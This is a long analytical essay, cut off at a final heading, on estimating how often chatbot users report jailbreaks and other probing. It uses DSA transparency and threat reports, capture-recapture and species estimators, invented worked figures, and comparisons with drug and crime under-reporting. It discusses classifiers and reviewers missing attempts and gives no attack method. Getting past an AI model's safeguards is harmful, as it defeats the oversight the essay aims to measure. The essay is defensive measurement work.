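According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the figures for 2025 cover EU users of ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the OpenAI Developer Forum and the first version of Sora, its video generator. The API isn't on the list. OpenAI counts each notice under the category its sender chose, even if it later decides that the content broke a different rule. Some notices lead to no action. An own-initiative action is one that OpenAI took without first receiving a notice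 or official order.

The two parts therefore count different things, messages received and actions taken, and OpenAI may take several actions over one piece of content. It also classes warnings to users as suspensions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company received 2,000 notices and took 400,000 actions on its own initiative, a ratio of 0.5%. If 100,000 of those actions were warnings and another 100,000 were second actions on the same content, removing them would double the ratio to 1% without any change in the number of notices.

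Even an exact ratio would have little to do with probing. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes the form for these notices as a way to report illegal content, and a gory scene in a novel is normally legal. Many of the services in OpenAI's report also let people come across material that someone else made or published, such as a GPT or a search result. But someone who got round a refusal in a private chat would have to report their own conversation.

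Anthropic's report is narrower, covering May to December 2025 and only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA. Anthropic says the templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Its figures include blocked web addresses, some of them blocked by the outside company that supplies its search results. A blocked address may have nothing to do with what the user was trying to get Claude to do. Comparing Anthropic's ratio with OpenAI's would mostly reflect differences in products and record-keeping.

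People sometimes use these forms to report what a chatbot wrote. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an account registered to a 13-year-old in Ireland to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, the company sent one reply within two weeks and didn't indicate which report it was answering. OpenAI may have reviewed the others without replying, and one account over two weeks is a small test.

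OpenAI may begin to publish figures more often. Khaleej Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the EU placed ChatGPT under stricter supervision on 31 August 2026, in the search engine category, and gave OpenAI four months to comply. Apple's app store and Bing, already on the European Commission's list, publish reports every six months. More frequent reports on the same template would still have the same problems as a measure of probing.

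### How the cases in threat reports came to light

Threat reports describe a few serious cases in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fraud, and describes them as the most notable cases, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Comparing those 40 networks with millions of banned accounts gives some idea of how selective the reports are.

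Cases that a company's own systems detect may never have been reported by anyone outside it. Anthropic says that it identifies worrying activity through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, but does not say how many cases come from each. Its study of hacking-related misuse drew on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. This suggests that internal detection finds many serious cases, although an investigation can begin with an outside tip.

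The individual case accounts often do not state how the activity was first detected. Anthropic's longest account of espionage covers a group it calls GTG-20006, whose targets included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Anthropic explains how the group worked and notes that Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods in July 2026, but does not say whether Microsoft, another partner or a classifier first drew attention to the group's accounts.

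OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has the same gap. One case involves fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims. The FBI and at least one impersonated firm had publicly warned about the scam, so OpenAI could have learned of it from those warnings or found the accounts independently. In another case, a romance scam probably run from Cambodia, some users told ChatGPT that they worked as scammers while asking for tax advice. Such messages would make the scam easy to identify, but OpenAI doesn't say that they led to its discovery.

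OpenAI cautions that its main evidence in the romance case is what the scammers typed, and that it can't verify their claims about victims and income. How much of this activity counts as probing is also debatable, because although OpenAI forbids using its models for fraud, a request to translate a friendly message gives the model no reason to refuse.

A clearer attempt came from an account that OpenAI linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

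Even when investigators study a case closely, the account holder may not be the person who made the attempt. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a log, their requests would have appeared under that company's name.

Another attacker in the same group claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into and extorted. The bounties were for flaws in ordinary software. If the claim is true, at least one person was reporting flaws to companies while attacking them, so it is risky to assume that malicious users never report.

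Developers could fill much of this gap by publishing, for each case, whether an outsider sent a tip and whether their own monitoring had flagged the account before the tip arrived. They probably already have these records. The cases could then be sorted into *a* (flagged and reported), *b* (flagged only) and *c* (reported only), at least for the serious misuse that investigators look into.

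## Estimating the attempts that no list contains

Any single search for probing, whether by a classifier or a team of reviewers, misses some cases. A second search will find some of the same cases and some new ones, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both searches missed. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists developed it to count animals they couldn't catch all at once.

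### From fish to accounts

The Danish marine biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used the method to estimate a population of plaice. In a made-up example, a biologist nets 100 fish, tags them and puts them back. Once the fish have mixed, the biologist nets 50 and finds tags on 10. A fifth of the second catch is tagged, so the 100 tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the whole population, which would be about 500.

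Call the first catch *n*₁, the second *n*₂, the number of tagged fish in the second *m* and the whole population *N*. The reasoning is that

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*

and therefore

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For probing, a "tag" is a place on the first list. Say that a classifier flags 800 accounts in September and staff confirm that all of them were probing. A second team, which can't see the flags, reviews accounts for the same month and finds 200 that were probing, of which 120 are also on the classifier's list. (These numbers, like all the account and method counts in the worked examples below, are invented.)

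| | Review found it | Review missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flagged it** | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| **Classifier missed it** | 80 | *about 450* | *about 530* |
| **Total** | 200 | *about 1,130* | *about 1,330* |

The simple formula gives 800 × 200 / 120 = 1,333. Analysts usually prefer Chapman's version:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 801 × 201 / 121 − 1 ≈ 1,330

The two lists contain 880 different accounts, so about 450 of the estimated 1,330 are on neither. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 1,190 to 1,470, which puts the number on neither list between 310 and 590.

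Chapman's correction makes almost no difference here, but it matters when the overlap is small. With lists of 20 and 10 and a single match, the simple formula gives 200 and Chapman's gives about 115. With no match, the simple formula fails because it divides by zero.

### What the formula assumes

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reviews the assumptions behind the simple estimate. The population has to be closed, meaning that no animals enter or leave between the two catches, but accounts do both. If the classifier's list covers September and the review covers October, anyone who stopped probing in between can't be on the second list, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. Using the same month for both lists helps, but if the company bans flagged accounts within a day, those people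 have little time to do anything reviewers might find.

The analyst also has to match the lists correctly. If 20 of the 120 matches go unnoticed, perhaps because one list records accounts and the other email addresses, the estimate rises from 1,330 to about 1,600. False entries also raise the estimate. If 200 of the 800 flags had been mistakes that the review didn't repeat, the real first list would have had 600 accounts and the correct estimate would have been 1,000. Raw flags are therefore unsafe to use as a list when probing is rare, since most of them may be wrong.

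The other two assumptions are that the lists are independent and that every case is equally likely to be caught. The equal-chance assumption only has to hold for one list. If the review finds 15% of every kind of prober, it will find 15% of the classifier's 800, whichever kinds the classifier tends to catch. A random sample of all accounts, including unflagged ones, comes closest to giving every case an equal chance, as long as the reviewers recognise the attempts they read.

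The estimated total leaves out attempts that have no chance of appearing on any list. For example, the developer's logs don't record someone probing a downloaded model at home, and a reviewer may never recognise the novelist's second request as an attempt.

### When the lists aren't independent

A crude attempt that pastes in a famous jailbreak is easy for a classifier to flag and easy for a reviewer to spot. Imagine that 4,000 accounts were really probing, 1,000 of them conspicuously and 3,000 subtly:

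| | Accounts | Classifier flags | Review finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 1,000 | 700 | 170 | 119 |
| Subtle | 3,000 | 100 | 30 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4,000** | **800** | **200** | **120** |

Within each row the two lists are independent (the review finds 17% of all the conspicuous accounts and 17% of those the classifier flagged). The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives about 1,330, a third of the true total. It implies that 450 accounts are on neither list, when the actual number is 3,120.

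The error goes the other way if the searches favour different kinds of attempt. Suppose the classifier works best in English and the reviewers were hired for their other languages:

| | Accounts | Classifier flags | Review finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 875 | 700 | 100 | 80 |
| Other languages | 250 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,125** | **800** | **200** | **120** |

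Now the true total is 1,125, and only 245 accounts are on neither list. The developer sees 800, 200 and 120 in both cases, so it cannot tell from those counts which case it is in. The interval of 1,190 to 1,470 contains neither true total because it allows for chance but not for dependence.

Analysts can split the data by language, or by how blatant the attempts are, then estimate each group separately and add up the results. This removes the error that comes from differences between the groups, but any error from differences that nobody recorded remains.

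A team's working habits can also make the two lists dependent. If reviewers start from flagged accounts, or engineers train the classifier on the reviewers' cases, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. If reviewers skip flagged accounts to save time, the overlap may disappear. For probing, the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high, because almost any method finds blatant attempts more easily. If the lists are clean and the matching is careful, a two-list estimate can therefore serve as a rough minimum.

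### What a third list adds

Return to the 4,000 accounts and add a survey of randomly chosen users who let the company match their answers to their accounts. Say that it picks up one prober in 20, conspicuous or not, so 200 in all. Each pair of lists now gives its own estimate:

| Pair of lists | Sizes | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and review | 800 and 200 | 120 | 1,333 |
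| Classifier and survey | 800 and 200 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Review and survey | 200 and 200 | 10 | 4,000 |

The disagreement is a sign of a problem that two lists could not have revealed, but it doesn't prove that 4,000 is right. The classifier and the review may both tend to catch blatant attempts, or the survey may attract people whom the other two tend to miss. The random selection is a good reason to trust the survey here, provided people answered honestly.

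Three lists also allow a model in which each pair may overlap more or less than chance would produce. There are seven counts to work with: 6 accounts on all three lists; 114, 34 and 4 on exactly two; and 646, 76 and 156 on exactly one. If the dependence between any two lists is the same for people on the third list as for people off it, the number on no list is

(6 × 646 × 76 × 156) / (114 × 34 × 4) = 2,964

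Adding the 1,036 accounts that are on at least one list gives an estimated total of 4,000. But if the smallest group had by chance contained two accounts instead of four, the estimate of missing accounts would have doubled. The condition about the third list is also an assumption, and it can't be tested with the seven counts.

### How well it worked on documents with known errors

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s to estimate how many errors remain in a program or design. Briand and colleagues recount that Harlan Mills planted artificial defects before testing and used the share that testers found to estimate how many natural defects remained. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Similarly, if a developer adds invented attempts to its traffic to test a classifier, those attempts may be much easier to detect than real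 ones.

A later approach has several people inspect the same document separately and compares what they find. Briand and colleagues tested it with data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals had looked for defects in requirements documents. The number of defects in each document was known. A 17-page description of a cash machine, for example, had 29. For each of eight documents, the team formed every possible combination of inspectors, applied six estimators and compared the estimates with the real number of defects.

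Estimates were typically too low. No estimator was satisfactory with two or three inspectors, and at three, one of the better ones still had a median error of more than 27%. With four or more, the best type of model had a median error between 5% and 16%. That type allows for some defects being harder to find than others, as subtle attempts are. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam's *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also attributes underestimates to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet.

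The NASA inspectors were all professionals doing the same task, so allowing for differences in their ability helped little. A classifier, a review team and a survey differ from one another far more than those inspectors did, so developers shouldn't expect errors as small as 5% to 16%, even with four lists.

### From attempts to methods

A developer that can't count every attempt may still want to know how many *kinds* of attempt it hasn't seen. Ecologists have the same problem with species, and their estimators need only a single sample. Suppose analysts label 300 attempts and find 60 distinct methods, of which 30 appear once and 10 appear twice.

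Anne Chao, a statistician, proposed a lower bound for the total number of species. If *S* is the number seen, *f*₁ the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice, then

total ≥ *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 60 + 30² / (2 × 10) = 105

So there are at least about 45 methods that the analysts haven't met. The formula comes from a simple case in which all *M* methods are equally popular and each turns up λ times on average. By the Poisson distribution, the numbers of methods seen zero times, once and twice are then about

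*M*e^(−λ), *M*λe^(−λ) and *M*λ²e^(−λ) / 2

Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first, which is the number unseen. If some methods are more popular than others, the expected number unseen can only be larger than the formula suggests, which is why it gives a minimum. (Like any estimate from a sample, it can still overshoot by chance.)

The other estimate is older. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate is the chance that the next attempt will use a method not yet in the sample:

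*f*₁ / *n* = 30 / 300 = 10%

This is because any of the 300 attempts could have arrived last. If it had, it would have introduced a new method only if no other attempt used the same one, which is true of 30 of them. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of this estimate at no more than 0.6179/*n* for *n* attempts. With 300 attempts, the typical error is at most about 4.5 percentage points.

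A 10% chance that the next attempt uses a new method doesn't determine how many methods remain unseen. That 10% could be spread across 45 methods or across 45,000 that hardly anybody uses. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) gives this as Chao's reason for offering a lower bound instead of a best guess. A developer deciding whether to label more data would look at the 10%, since it can expect a new method about once in ten attempts. A developer worried that one rare method could do serious harm would look at the estimated number of unseen methods, since even a small share of traffic could include such a method.

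Both estimates assume that attempts are independent draws from the same mix of methods. A user who sends 40 variations of a private trick breaks this assumption and makes the trick look common, even though only one person knows it. Counting how many accounts used each method, with *n* as the number of accounts, avoids this problem. The mix also changes when a developer blocks a method or someone posts one on a forum, so September's 10% may not hold in October.

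### What counts as the same method

If analysts counted every rewording as a new method, nearly all methods would appear only once and the estimates would rise sharply. If they grouped everything involving a fictional character under "role-play", rare methods within that group would not be counted separately, and few methods would seem left to discover.

Even modest changes in how attempts are grouped into methods can affect the estimates. Suppose a second analyst decides that 10 of the 30 methods seen once are rewordings of common ones. That leaves 50 methods, of which 20 appear once and 10 twice. Chao's bound drops from 105 to 70 and the Good–Turing estimate from 10% to 6.7% for the same 300 attempts.

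One workable rule is to count two attempts as the same method if a single fix would stop both. This grouping is close to the one a developer cares about, but engineers may have to build the fix before they can tell whether it stops both attempts. It is probably better to write the categories down before labelling, have two people apply them, and publish estimates for both a broad and a narrow version of the categories.

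Another problem is that attempts combining several methods can make the Good–Turing estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program whose 100th test run enters a part of the code that no earlier run had reached. The number of pieces of code seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that by the 100 runs gives a Good–Turing estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3 in 100. Likewise, if the 30 methods seen once had occurred in 18 of the 300 attempts, the estimated chance of seeing a new method would be 6%, not 10%.

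### The record in fuzz testing

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared this to a survey of species, with each input as an animal and each path through the program's code as a species. He used the estimators to judge when a fuzzer had run long enough.

His example is a week-long run on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate was 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. Chao's formula gives a total of about 6,370 paths from the 12-hour data and about 5,200 from the 24-hour data. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

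Liyanage and colleagues tried seven estimators, including versions of Chao's, on five small programs where they could establish the true amount of reachable code. Early in each run, the estimates were too low. Later, all but one of the estimators were too high, by up to 15% on average, before approaching the true amount as testing continued.

On six larger programs, they found "false peaks", estimated totals that the fuzzer later exceeded. After one day on the video program FFmpeg, the seven estimates ranged from 15,362 to 17,237 blocks of code. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had already covered 22,555.

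Part of the error in these estimates may come from the way fuzzers adapt. Many adjust their inputs according to what worked before, so Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, warn that the chance of finding a given error rises over time. People who probe chatbots also learn from refusals and from each other. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, propose to test whether fuzzers' adaptation explains the low estimates by comparing fuzzers that adapt with fuzzers that don't. But *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), by much of the same team, reports that existing estimators are often too high, so it remains unclear whether the estimates tend to be too low or too high.

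### No published use on AI attacks

No published study seems to have used capture-recapture, Chao's bound or the Good–Turing estimate to count attacks on AI systems. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Good–Turing, but for the false statements that language models produce.

The closest work is *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates jailbreaks as rare events across a whole population of users. The analyst sets the share of hostile users instead of estimating it, because the public collections of test requests are too small to model how a real population behaves. One has about 200 distinct requests, and the team's own set had only about 2,000 even after they added variants.

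Searches of chat logs for known jailbreaks, like the one by Zhao and colleagues, can't fill the gap either, because they miss the rare methods that these estimates depend on. Someone would have to draw a random sample of conversations, pick out the attempts and sort them by method without a ready-made list of methods. A developer could do this with its own logs and run the two-list estimate on the same month's data.

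## Calculating the reporting rate from all the evidence

No developer seems to have published enough data to calculate a real reporting rate, so this worked example uses made-up figures for an invented chatbot. Its results are not evidence of how often real users report. The chatbot has 1 million accounts, one per person, and its users hold 200 million conversations a year. An attempt means one conversation that involves probing, however many messages it takes.

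### Filling in the four cells

The developer's staff have confirmed 300,000 of the year's flagged conversations as probing. They have also labelled a random sample of the unflagged ones, and about one in 1,000 was an attempt that monitoring had missed. There were almost 200 million unflagged conversations, so monitoring missed about 200,000 attempts. Adding the confirmed ones gives a total of about 500,000, or 0.25% of all conversations. Users reported 250 of these attempts, and monitoring had flagged 200 of those 250.

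| | Somebody reported it | Nobody reported it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring flagged it** | *a* = 200 | *b* = 299,800 | 300,000 |
| **Monitoring missed it** | *c* = 50 | *d* = 199,950 | 200,000 |
| **Total** | 250 | 499,750 | 500,000 |

The reporting rate is (*a* + *c*) / *N* = 250 / 500,000 = 0.05%, or one conversation in 2,000.

The value of *d* depends on the labelled sample. If staff label 10,000 unflagged conversations and find 10 attempts, the number missed could be from about 95,000 to 370,000, which puts the reporting rate between 0.037% and 0.063%. If they label 50,000 and find 50 attempts, the range for the reporting rate narrows to 0.044% to 0.056%.

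Labelling that many conversations is expensive, and a developer might hope to avoid it by treating detections and reports as two independent lists, as in capture-recapture. The formula then gives

300,000 × 250 / 200 = 375,000

with a 95% interval of about 353,000 to 400,000. The true total is 500,000. Monitoring caught 80% of the reported attempts, and the formula assumes that it caught 80% of the others too, when it really caught 60%. In this example, people mostly report blatant attempts, which a classifier also finds easily. The mistake cuts the estimate of *d* from 199,950 to 74,950 and raises the reporting rate to 0.067%.

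### Converting between people and conversations

Suppose a survey of the same product finds that 25% of users probed it during the year. That seems to contradict the 0.25% from the logs, but the two figures agree once they are in the same unit:

share of conversations = share of users who probed × attempts per prober / conversations per user

If each prober made two attempts and the average user had 200 conversations, the share is 0.25 × 2 / 200 = 0.25%. In this case, 250,000 people made two attempts each. If every report came from a different person, 250 of the 250,000 reported something, so the reporting rate per prober is 0.1%.

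The weakest input is the figure of two attempts per prober. The same logs would also fit 50,000 people making ten attempts each, in which case only 5% of users probed and 0.5% of probers reported. The 250 reports may also have come from a small number of people. If 50 hobbyists sent them all, only 0.02% of the original estimate of 250,000 probers reported anything.

Crime statisticians avoid some of this guesswork by counting both incidents and victims. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 Americans aged 12 or over, and the share of people who were victims at least once, 1.45%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.6 victimizations per victim. A developer could publish the equivalent figures for probing from its account records.

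The formula uses the share of users who probed *this year*, but a survey that asks whether people have *ever* tried doesn't measure that share. Suppose the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had tried only once did so at evenly spread times in the 20 months between ChatGPT's release and the survey. Then 40% of those attempts were more than a year old. If the survey had been taken four years after the release, 75% would have been.

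In a second invented example, the product is the same size and 25% of users have probed it at some time, but only 10% did so this year, again twice each. Those users made 200,000 attempts, so 250 reports give a reporting rate of 0.125%. An analyst who used the 25% figure would get 500,000 attempts and a rate of 0.05%. The US crime survey limits this problem by asking only about the previous six months.

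### Linking reports to logged attempts

The most direct way to measure reporting is to trace every message received to the conversation behind it. Suppose the first product's developer received 400 messages. Staff find that 70 repeat an earlier message, 45 concern another year or another product, and 35 match nothing in the log. That leaves the 250 in the table. Dividing all 400 by 500,000 would have given a rate of 0.08% instead of 0.05%.

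A medical study shows what can happen without this step. In *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006) compared British hospital records for 1996 to 2000 with side effects reported to the national Yellow Card scheme. They matched the two datasets by time, place and type of illness. Across 20 kinds of reaction, the ratio of total reports to total hospital cases ranged from 0 to 130%. Because the ratio exceeded 100% for at least one reaction, some reports of that reaction must have concerned cases missing from the hospital figures.

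Staff should match each report to the logged attempt as it arrives, while the log still exists. Starting from the attempts and looking for reports is less useful, because a random sample of 10,000 attempts would contain only about five reported ones, too few for a reliable rate. The developer should therefore count every report for the numerator and estimate the denominator from a labelled sample.

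If the reports and the sample cover different amounts of traffic, both have to be expressed per unit of use. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for two eye medicines in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared side effects reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with those found by active follow-up per 10,000 daily doses used. The invented chatbot has 1.25 reports and 2,500 attempts per million conversations, so its reporting rate is again 0.05%.

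The log can't show why people stayed silent or whether they told somebody else. To find out, the developer could send a short question to a sample of users with a flagged conversation, asking whether they told anyone about it and whom.

Survey answers from flagged users would be a poor source for the reporting rate itself. In the invented case, users reported 0.067% of flagged attempts and 0.025% of missed ones, so a sample of flagged users would overstate the rate. The sample would also include so few people who had reported an attempt that careless answers could easily outnumber true claims of reporting. Checking the claims against the reports received would remove most of the false ones, but the developer should ask for consent before linking an answer to an account. An outside survey firm could do the matching and return only totals.

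People also have reason to be wary, because the company asking whether they broke its rules can close their accounts. It could promise not to use the answers for enforcement, though some people won't believe it. A fraudster who receives the question also learns that monitoring flagged something. Sending the same question to a random set of unflagged users would hide who had been flagged and reach some people whose attempts monitoring missed. The question may prompt some people to report, so the developer should count reports that arrive afterwards separately.

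Many people won't answer. If 60% of reporters replied but only 20% of everyone else did, the reporting rate among respondents would be about three times the true rate.

### Successful, serious and new

Most of the 500,000 attempts failed or produced something harmless. Suppose staff sort the attempts by whether each one worked, whether the answer could have helped someone do serious harm, and whether the method was new to the company.

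| Counted | Number | Reported | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 500,000 | 250 | 0.05% |
| Successful attempts | 200,000 | 220 | 0.11% |
| Successful and serious attempts | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Distinct methods used in the serious ones | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Those methods that were new to the developer | 20 | 8 | 40% |

A company could truthfully publish either 0.05% or 40%. The last row is the most relevant to safety, but 40% is probably too high because the calculation includes methods the developer knows only from reports but leaves out unreported methods that staff didn't find in the logs.

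Suppose staff found 15 of the 20 new methods in the logs. Users had reported three of those 15, as well as the five that were missing from the logs. Among the methods that staff found independently, the reporting rate is 3 / 15, or 20%. Even that may be too high if the methods people report are also easier to find. With only 15 methods, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

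### Low, middle and high cases

For all attempts, the calculation comes down to three inputs:

reporting rate = matched reports × share of attempts that monitoring catches / confirmed detections

Each input has a plausible range. The number of matched reports would be 285 if the 35 unmatched messages were genuine, and 220 if 30 of the matches were wrong. The number of confirmed detections depends on how staff treat doubtful cases, such as requests for violent fiction. The share that monitoring catches could be far below 60%, as it was for the general moderation tools tested on ToxicChat.

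| Input | Lowest rate | Middle | Highest rate | Effect of this input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reports | 220 | 250 | 285 | 1.3 times |
| Confirmed detections | 350,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1.75 times |
| Share that monitoring catches | 20% | 60% | 80% | 4 times |
| **Total attempts** | **1,750,000** | **500,000** | **250,000** | |
| **Reporting rate** | **0.013%** | **0.05%** | **0.11%** | **9 times** |

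The share of attempts that monitoring catches affects the estimate most, so the developer would learn more from labelling unflagged conversations than from tracing the last 35 messages. The two outer cases are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. In every column, users report fewer than 0.2% of attempts. The developer can therefore be confident that reporting is rare for this product, although the exact rate is uncertain by a factor of nine.

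None of the cases includes attempts on copies of a model that people run themselves.

### Drug side effects and crime

Medicine and criminology have measured under-reporting for decades. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the side effects researchers found through intensive searches with the side effects reported to an official system. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

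Tapp and Coen's survey asked Americans whether the police had learned of each crime. In England and Wales, a similar survey covers fraud and computer misuse (mainly hacking and viruses). The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* gives the shares of these offences reported in the year to September 2024, either to the police or to Action Fraud, which was then the national reporting service.

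| What happened | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Drug side effects, median study | 6% |
| Specific serious drug reactions, median study | 15% |
| Computer misuse, England and Wales | 1 in 15 |
| Fraud, England and Wales | 1 in 7 |
| Household theft other than burglary and car theft, US | 25% |
| Violent crime, US | 48% |
| Car theft, US | 75% |

Serious cases tend to be reported at higher rates, as with the invented product, but not always. Across five hospital studies in the 2006 review, a median of 95% of the more serious reactions went unreported. Individual studies vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national programme, and an Australian hospital where staff reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

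The 94% figure is also old. Two later reviews don't replace it because they look at why people don't report: García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, and Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*. For Germany, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that no current estimates of under-reporting exist.

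None of these percentages applies to chatbots. A burglary victim wants the property back, and a doctor who reports a side effect is usually doing part of the job. But someone who got round a chatbot's refusal has often got what they wanted, and would be reporting their own breach of the rules. Some of the reasons for not reporting in Tapp and Coen's report also apply here, such as thinking the matter too trivial or expecting the police to do nothing. Computer misuse is perhaps the closest comparison, but there the person reporting is the victim.

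Hazell and Shakir's rate also has a different denominator, because it covers only reactions that intensive searching found. It corresponds to *a* / (*a* + *b*) in the four cells. For the invented product, that is 200 / 300,000, or 0.067%, compared with 0.05% for all attempts.

The lessons about method carry over better. One is that reports can rise while the thing reported becomes rarer. In the year to March 2025, the UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that computer misuse fell by 32%, to 692,000 incidents, but the offences recorded by Action Fraud rose by 36%, to 55,576. A developer that receives more reports after improving its form can't conclude that probing has increased.

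Comparing a survey with official records is also easy to get wrong. In *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, Remrey and Tinney (2026) report that the survey found 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 US households in 2024, of which respondents said the police knew about 29.8. Police data showed 17.9 per 1,000 residents. The police rate is lower, but it represents more crimes, roughly 6 million compared with 4 million, because the country has about 340 million residents and only 134 million households. The police figures include thefts from shops and other businesses, which a household survey doesn't cover. A developer would create the same mismatch if it divided reports from all its customers, including businesses, by attempts on its consumer app.

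The wording of a survey can also change the denominator. The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* gives a 2024 property crime rate of 138.0 per 1,000 households, presumably from the redesigned questionnaire that half of that year's sample received. The new questionnaire has shorter, more specific questions and may cover more offences, such as vandalism. If the rate of reported crimes stayed at 29.8, the share reported would drop from 30% to 22%.

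A developer that hosts its own model can draw a random sample from nearly everything its users typed, for as long as it keeps the logs. This gives it an advantage over the police and drug regulators, who have no record of the crimes and side effects that nobody noticed or reported.

### Checking someone else's estimate

1. **Unit and period.** Both halves of the fraction should count the same thing (people, conversations or methods) over the same months. "Ever" doesn't count as a period.
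2. **Coverage.** Look for reports from business customers or other products in the numerator when the denominator covers only the consumer app.
3. **Matching.** If nobody linked the reports to particular attempts, duplicates and old cases may have inflated the rate.
4. **Missed attempts.** A denominator made only of flagged attempts leaves out *c* and *d*. One made of raw flags may consist mostly of mistakes.
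5. **Independence.** If the total comes from the overlap between reports and detections, it is probably too low and the reporting rate too high.
6. **Selection of cases.** A high rate may apply only to serious or new methods, and may include methods that the developer knows solely from reports.
7. **The interval.** It often covers only the luck of the sample. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, points out that the US crime survey's intervals leave out measurement error and bias from people who don't answer, although only about 49% of those selected took part.
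8. **The weakest input.** Halve it and double it. If the conclusion changes, the estimate can't support it.
9. **Borrowed figures.** A claim that users report 6% of attempts may simply be the 94% from medicine.

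## Building a reporting channel that people will use

It matters little if the novelist never uses the reporting channel. In the invented example, the 500,000 attempts included 20 serious methods that were new to the developer, and users reported eight of them. A better channel would bring in more of the other twelve without giving staff a lot of gory scenes to read. The people most likely to find such methods may fear losing their accounts, want to publish, or have given up after an earlier message went unanswered.

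### What to accept, and where to put the button

If a company accepts reports of every kind of problem, people don't have to work out whether they have found a "vulnerability", an "incident" or neither, but staff have more reports to sort. A narrow scope means fewer reports to sort, but some people will read "out of scope" and give up.

A company can accept a report without paying for it. Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its security bounty put jailbreaks out of scope, then give an email address for reporting them. This is better than only excluding them, but readers have to get past the exclusion to find the address, which could easily come first. OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security bounties, which helps people who picked the wrong one, but it doesn't help with most jailbreaks, which the safety programme excludes.

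A report button under the chatbot's answer helps users who don't know a reporting channel exists, because they see it at the moment they find something. It can also attach the conversation. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted an automatic link to the session, not just a box for typing a reference. Staff then wouldn't have to match reports to the log by hand, and hobbyists with messy notes could still show what happened. A plain thumbs-down is a poor substitute because users also click it when an answer merely disappoints them, so serious findings get mixed in with ordinary complaints.

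People who use a model through the API, inside another firm's product or on their own machine don't have the report button. They need a public form and need to know which one to use.

### How FLARE-AI works

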